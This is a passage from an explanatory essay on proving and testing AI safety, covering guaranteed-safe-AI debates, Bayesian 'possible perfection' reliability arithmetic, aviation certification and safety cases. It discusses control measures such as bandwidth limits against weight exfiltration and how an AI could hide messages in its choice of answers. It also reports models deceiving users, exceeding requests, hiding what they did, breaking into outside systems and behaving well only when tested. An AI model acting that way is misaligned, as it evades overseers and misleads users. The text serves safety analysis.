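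This method works for unknown values of known quantities, but not for dangers missing from the model. A DNA sequence that cannot enter a human cell might still encode a toxin or infect a crop. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists cannot yet identify much of the genetic material found in the human body. That may be too pessimistic now that AI is speeding up research, but even a proof for every listed danger would not show that the list is complete.

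Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's own model of the world may also be as hard for people to read as the rest of its network.

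### Estimates, guarantees and doubt about the model

Dickson objects to advocates of guaranteed safe AI presenting estimates of how likely a system is to fail as guarantees, but not to the estimates themselves, which engineers also make for bridges and drones. A reader replies that the 2024 paper does not promise a failure rate of zero, and that a proof can establish an upper bound on a probability. Dickson answers that only bounds very close to zero would be useful against the worst threats. If a DNA machine had a 1 per cent chance of producing a pathogen on each attempt, an attacker who made a hundred independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting one.

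Dickson is right that a bound has to be very low to stop a persistent attacker. Tegmark and Omohundro also invited the criticism by writing about an AI that provably never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. But a proved bound is still different from an estimate, because nobody can dispute it without disputing an assumption. How much such a bound is worth therefore depends on how sure people are of the assumptions:

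$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model right}) + P(\text{model wrong}).$$

Suppose a proof shows that the risk is at most $10^{-9}$ if the world model is right, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. The overall risk is then at most 0.010000001, or about 1 per cent. Lowering the proof's bound to $10^{-12}$ would barely change that figure, but halving the chance that the model is wrong would almost halve it.

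A wrong model may do no damage, so the risk of harm can be lower than the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is 1 per cent and harm follows in only one in 1,000 of those cases, the risk is about one in 100,000. But the one-in-1,000 figure has to come from evidence other than the proof, and an adversary who looks for errors in the model will make it much higher.

Doubts about separate assumptions add up. If a proof needs ten assumptions and each is 99.9 per cent certain, it supports a bound of only about 1 per cent on the probability of failure. To claim a bound of $10^{-9}$, people would have to be more certain of the whole set of assumptions than tests could ever make them, since by Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic the tests would have to run for billions of hours without a failure.

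Dalrymple and colleagues include a calculation of this type for systems that run for a long time. If the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the guarantee falls from 99.6 per cent after an hour to 91.7 per cent after a day and 7.5 per cent after 30 days.

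One proposal is to approve an AI for a short period at a time and have it shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the next period. This makes each proof easier but does not on its own reduce the accumulated doubt, because 720 separate one-hour guarantees also come to 7.5 per cent over 30 days. It helps with this if people use the breaks to correct the model, or if a runtime monitor detects errors before they do damage.

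Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such worries that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs puts them in writing. This helps regulators, who can then question the assumptions. For example, a regulator who reads that the vehicle in front can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second can ask what happens if that vehicle hits a lorry and stops faster. If a model has only passed many tests, the regulator may never learn that anyone relied on such an assumption.

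### Whether the proofs would come in time

In 2024 Dickson accepted that AI would probably help to find proofs, but expected that only superintelligent AI would greatly help with world models and specifications, and that this help would come too late. Omohundro was more hopeful and reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026.

Omohundro's optimism about proofs was justified. The software proofs of 2026 and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis went well beyond his forecast. They greatly weaken the objections that formal verification takes too much expert labour and that its rarity shows it is impractical. If someone has a good model of a power grid and a precise specification, an AI may now be able to supply a proof that would have taken more expert labour than any team had in 2024.

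They do much less to answer the objections about harm and world models. An AI can draft a model of a power grid and suggest cases that the specification forgot, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expresses hope for assistants that do this. But a proof checker cannot compare the draft with the real grid. That comparison still requires measurements, and someone has to read the result. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, so ARIA is paying for tools that help people examine them.

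Hatfield-Dodds's objection about network size also stands. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far too many for current verification tools. The largest problem in the tools' 2026 competition had 138 million. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this limit by checking what the network proposes instead of the network itself, which is possible for a valve setting but not for an essay.

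Hatfield-Dodds also warns against relying on AI that only writes verified software. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks. And someone can always turn the software-writing AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and passing the answer to a robot.

ARIA's experience shows another way guarantees can come too late. The same progress that made proofs easy to produce also brought powerful AI into general use before anyone had a gatekeeper ready.

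### Proofs about the software around a model

A narrower aim is to prove properties of the software that surrounds an AI, such as limits on what the AI can access. The 2025 Singapore Consensus recommends this kind of work. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the AI itself. Despite the sweeping claims of 2023, Omohundro described the main goal in 2024 as protecting infrastructure against AI attacks.

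The theorems would state, for example, that an agent cannot open files outside one folder, contact an address not on an approved list, spend more than a set amount, or keep running after an operator presses stop. Like a proof about a sandbox, they hold for any neural network and need only a minimal world model.

Such limits can still support conclusions about the world. Suppose a network's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and cannot be compressed, and the software provably lets at most one gigabyte a day leave the building. An AI would then need at least 1,000 days to send a copy of itself to another computer, which gives its operators time to notice. The only further assumption is that the weights cannot leave another way, such as on a disk carried by an employee.

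An AI could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 different plans would pass the gatekeeper, picking one can convey ten bits of information. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring proof that the approved answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, so the essay also suggests a weaker alternative, which is to limit how much information the choice can carry.

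HACMS, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, provides evidence that verified software resists attack. Ammann reports that its verified components, including seL4, withstood skilled attackers' attempts to break them on real systems, among them a helicopter with people on board. AI could make such verification affordable for many more systems.

A limit on network access might also have prevented the four incidents in which a mistake in the set-up let Claude break into outside systems. But a proof that the limit held would have had to cover the set-up people actually used, not only the program they meant to run.

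Hardware raises the same difficulty. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. Omohundro proposes hardware that holds secret keys and erases them if it detects tampering, after which the machine can no longer identify itself as genuine. This makes fraud harder, but people still have to trust the sensors that detect tampering and the factory that installed them.

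Even perfect access limits don't control what an AI does with the access it has. An agent that may write only to a company's customers can still mislead them. One that may only advise an engineer can recommend opening the wrong valve, and the engineer may do it. Customers and engineers can therefore predict some things the agent will never do, but little about how it will behave towards them.

The limits also apply only where people install them. Omohundro noted in 2024 that a fairly capable open model could already run on a $90 computer, and its owner need not install a gatekeeper. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a hostile AI might build hidden infrastructure of its own, a problem Omohundro called potentially huge. One idea was a network of sensors that provably report only signs of a hidden AI, so that rival countries could agree to let them in. Omohundro did not yet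 know how this would work out.

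## Combining proof and testing in one argument for safety

A theorem about what an agent can reach doesn't establish how the agent behaves within those limits, which people can learn only from tests. Judging the whole system therefore requires both kinds of evidence, but combining them is awkward because a theorem is either true of the system or not, while tests support an estimated failure rate. Researchers who assess flight software and reactor protection systems have found a way to express both as probabilities.

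### Possible perfection

*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gave an early formal account of the idea, which Bev Littlewood, John Rushby, Peter Bishop and others have since developed. An assessor treats a proof as evidence that the software may have no relevant faults, and assigns a probability to that. The probability stays below 1 because the trusted base may contain errors. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) mentions mistaken requirements and faults in the proof tools as examples.

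"Perfect" has a narrow meaning here. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define it as never failing in a specific operating environment. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) count only faults that would break a safety requirement, so a flight controller with a misspelt menu can still count as perfect.

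If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system has no such fault, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will never fail. But passengers would also want to know how often the system would fail if it did have a fault. A 10 per cent chance of a fault that caused failure on one flight in a hundred would be unacceptable. Tests can provide evidence about whether the system would fail that often.

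### The calculation

Let $\theta$ be the probability that the system has no fault, and suppose that a faulty system fails with probability $q$ on each trial. After $n$ trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives an expected failure rate of

$$E = \frac{(1-\theta)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-q)^n}.$$

The denominator is the chance that the system completes $n$ trials without failing. The numerator is the chance that the system is faulty, completes those $n$ trials without failing, and then fails on the next one.

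Nobody knows $q$, so the assessor uses whichever value makes $E$ largest. If $q$ were large, the system would almost certainly have failed during the tests. If $q$ were tiny, it would hardly ever fail afterwards. The worst value lies in between. For $\theta = 0.9$ and $n = 10{,}000$ it is about $1.04 \times 10^{-4}$, or one failure in 9,600 trials, and then

$$E \approx \frac{0.1 \times 1.04 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.354}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.354} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-6}.$$

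Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the 10 per cent over several failure rates can't give a worse result than putting it all on the worst one.

An assessor who has no proof and considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would have an expected rate of $1/(n+2)$, or about $10^{-4}$, after the same 10,000 clean trials. Being 90 per cent sure of perfection therefore makes the expected rate about 25 times lower. Without that confidence, the assessor would need roughly 250,000 clean trials to reach the same rate.

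| Confidence that there is no fault | Highest expected failure rate after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 50% | $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 90% | $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 99% | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that it is optimistic to combine the 90 per cent with the assumption that, if there is a fault, all failure rates are equally likely. The assumption looks pessimistic because a faulty system would then fail half the time on average. But a few clean trials practically rule out such high rates, so almost all the remaining belief moves to "no fault". After 10,000 clean trials the expected failure rate is about $10^{-9}$, some 3,500 times lower than the worst case, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the assumption about failure rates, which nobody had evidence for.

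### What the calculation assumes

Like the $3/n$ bound, the calculation requires independent trials that match real use, a judge who notices every failure, and a system that stays the same. The 90 per cent must also come from something other than the tests, or the assessor will count the same evidence twice.

Whether the tests are independent matters less if the system might have no faults. A very long run of tests without a failure may mean that the system is reliable or that the tests were nearly copies of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who takes seriously the possibility that the tests were near copies. If the system must have some fault, further tests without a failure can eventually reduce that assessor's confidence in the system, because they make it more likely that the tests were near copies. This can't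 happen if the system might have no faults.

A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and an assessor who assumes the worst case must then accept that the failure rate may be very high. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is appropriate, because engineers take a product that fails in this way out of service and fix it, which creates a new product that needs a new argument. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to records that include some failures, but the assessor must then specify more detailed beliefs about the failure rate beforehand.

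### Where the 90 per cent could come from

For a flight controller, engineers can estimate the probability that no dangerous faults remain from the manufacturer's record with similar products, or from the number of faults the proof is likely to have missed. Suppose that comparable programs contain an average of two dangerous faults before verification, that the number follows a Poisson distribution, and that verification removes 95 per cent of them. An average of 0.1 faults then remains, and the chance of having none is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 per cent.

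Both inputs are hard to obtain. Even if an old product has run for a long time without trouble, nobody can be certain that it has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The 123 libraries that Anthropic verified could start such a record if someone counts the crashes that users report in them.

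There is indirect evidence that careful development makes systems far more reliable than tests can show. Bishop supposes that tests can demonstrate a rate of about one failure in 10,000 hours. With 100 critical systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, that rate would allow 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40 from all causes, but people knew this only after the aircraft had flown.

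In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that regulators in effect build up confidence in stages. When a new type of aircraft enters service, regulators need to be confident only about the few that will fly in the next six months. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports a larger fleet for the following six months. The fleet can grow fairly rapidly. If an assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the software is fault-free, and the coming period contains nine times as many flights as all the failure-free ones so far, the worst-case chance of no failure in that period is still about 93 per cent.

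Bishop adds a fallback in case the claim of perfection is wrong. If there are $N$ dangerous faults, engineers successfully fix one after a failure with probability $p_{\text{fix}}$, and a failure causes an accident with probability $p_{\text{acc}}$, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's whole life is at most

$$\frac{N\,p_{\text{acc}}}{p_{\text{fix}}}.$$

With one fault, a 10 per cent chance of a fix and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, this is 0.01. That figure applies if airlines ground the fleet until each attempted fix is finished, and it roughly doubles if they keep flying for the three months a fix takes. The argument doesn't apply well to chatbots, because developers seldom withdraw them after a failure and can't be sure that retraining has removed a fault without adding another.

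### What aviation lets proof replace

The main standard for airliner software, DO-178C, contains lists of objectives, such as checking that the code matches its requirements. The number of objectives depends on how serious a failure would be. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, set these numbers beside the failure rates associated with each level:

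| Software level | Objectives | Associated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | $10^{-3}$ |
| C | 62 | $10^{-5}$ |
| B | 69 | $10^{-7}$ |
| A | 71 | $10^{-9}$ |

Level A adds two objectives and requires more of the checking to be independent, but these changes can hardly make failures a hundred times rarer. Rushby and colleagues think the extra work instead makes certifiers more confident that the software has no dangerous fault. They proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives were supposed to catch.

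A supplement from 2011, DO-333, allows manufacturers to use proofs in place of some tests. For example, testers would normally check a function that limits how far an aircraft's rudder can turn at a given airspeed by running it on ordinary and extreme values and measuring which parts of the code those tests reach. Under DO-333, the manufacturer can instead prove that the command stays within the limit for every airspeed and pilot input. It then has to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer also has to show that the compiled program keeps the property. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs when it developed software for the A380.

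The manufacturer still has to run the software on the real flight computer, because the theorem about the rudder function would be true even if the airspeed sensor sent its data in a format the software doesn't expect, or the processor responded too late to a signal. Only a test on that computer would reveal these faults.

### Whether a language model could be "possibly perfect"

No figure comparable to the flight controller's 90 per cent exists for a language model as a whole. Nobody has an exact requirement to prove, and every leading model has at some point given harmful advice or broken its instructions. One failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, so the calculation can't be applied to these models.

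The argument could start with a narrower kind of fault, such as a lasting hidden aim to harm people, which even a model that makes many mistakes may not have. An assessor could then claim to be 90 per cent sure that the model has no such aim, and clean tests would count for more. But the 90 per cent would have to come from experience with earlier models or from measurements inside the network. Researchers have no record of how often either is right, because they rarely find out for certain what a model's aims were.

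The idea works better for a system that contains a network. *Safe AI* (2022) treats everything in an autonomous system except its learned perception unit as possibly perfect, and separately estimates how likely that unit is to be faulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to a classifier in a driverless car, using separate probabilities for the two ways the classifier can be wrong.

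People can also place a proved safeguard beside a tested network. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, build on a result by Littlewood and Rushby about systems with two channels, which fail only if both channels fail. One channel is complicated and people test it. The other is simple enough to be perfect. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is then at most

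$$P(\text{tested channel fails}) \times P(\text{simple channel is imperfect}).$$

Suppose tests show that one in 10,000 commands issued by a network controlling a town's water valves is dangerous, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the filter meant to block such commands has a fault. Then the expected rate of dangerous commands getting through is at most one in a million.

Multiplying like this is usually a mistake, because two programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. It is valid here because whether the filter has a fault doesn't depend on the next input, and the formula assumes that a faulty filter lets through every dangerous command. The bound therefore holds even if the network searches for commands that the filter misses, provided that the tests measured the network's failure rate correctly. But an assessor who has misunderstood which commands are dangerous will be wrong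 about both the network and the filter.

### How AI developers argue for safety in 2026

In industries such as nuclear power, operators often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

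OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's precautions by stage. Researchers first keep a model in a sandbox. When staff begin to use it, researchers test its alignment and monitor it closely, and before release they add protections against misuse. The sandbox is the most promising of these precautions for formal proof.

Anthropic's published evidence about Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, consists mainly of tests, including the trials in a weakened sandbox. It also includes readings of the model's internals that linked its awareness of being tested to its choices. Anthropic's 2026 risk report adds an argument from experience with earlier models. None of this is proof, and Anthropic's no-crash theorems are not about Claude.

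### When a test is enough

Tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded from tests that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards before release.

On 28 September 2026, the day it published its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it went beyond what people had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model also failed to tell people about things it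 had or had not done.

A few hundred tests can be enough for such a decision. By the rule of three, 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching a model that deceives its user in one task out of 100. Showing that it does so in fewer than one task in a million takes three million clean results. Evaluation awareness makes this difference larger, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. A clean result can therefore be worthless as evidence, while a bad result usually still counts against the model.

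However, the tests did not determine how much deception was too much. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

### What the EU's code asks for

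The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. For each of these models, a developer that signs up must send the EU's AI Office a report, close to a safety case, that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

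The code calls mostly for empirical evidence, including monitoring after release and evaluations such as simulations and attempts to break the model. Some of the evaluators usually come from outside the company, and evaluators must try to reduce the risk that the model deceives them. The code's examples of possible safety measures include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees, but developers don't have to use them, so they can comply without proving anything. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices align with the code and with California's law on the most advanced AI.

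### Confirmation bias

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed its safety case the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so the people writing the case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An outside company whose job was to give independent advice did not stop them.

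The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety arguments have a general weakness, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe instead. AI developers have an even stronger motive to reach a favourable conclusion, because they write the safety argument for a product they want to sell.

In the calculation above, the bias would affect the 90 per cent figure. If an unbiased assessor would have said 50 per cent, the worst-case failure rate is seven times higher than the developer claims.

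Defenders of safety cases reply that the author can be required to list the strongest objections and answer each one, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended shorter ones called "risk cases". These are reasonable improvements, though the example of the Nimrod's independent adviser shows that outside review helps only if the reviewers are willing to object.

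### False precision

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to assigning failure rates to software at all. Unlike metal, software doesn't wear out in ways that engineers can measure, and its chance of failing may change from one run to the next. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also quote a warning in DO-178C that developing software to a particular level does not imply a failure rate for it.

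The tests in the leap-year example didn't match real use because they left out a date that was certain to come. More hours of the same tests would not have helped, but a proof covering every date would have exposed the fault. The example is a good reason to distrust a failure rate based only on running time, but a weaker reason to reject combining tests with proof.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Two experts who disagree about which development practices are safer also disagree about how often accidents will follow, and they can express that disagreement as probabilities. If the calculation shows poor grounds for confidence before release, Littlewood and Strigini count that as a benefit.

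Calculating the expected failure rate can also expose careless reasoning. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that an engineer who is 99 per cent sure that a system's failure rate is below $10^{-5}$ can't safely claim even $10^{-3}$. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent is the probability that the system always fails, and the expected failure rate is then just over 1 in 100, ten times the claimed rate.

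They also describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The disagreement led to a review of the whole plant, which found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 would be enough because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the weaker claim based on how the software was developed and extensive analysis of its code. Extensive testing under realistic conditions supported the claim after they had licensed the reactor.
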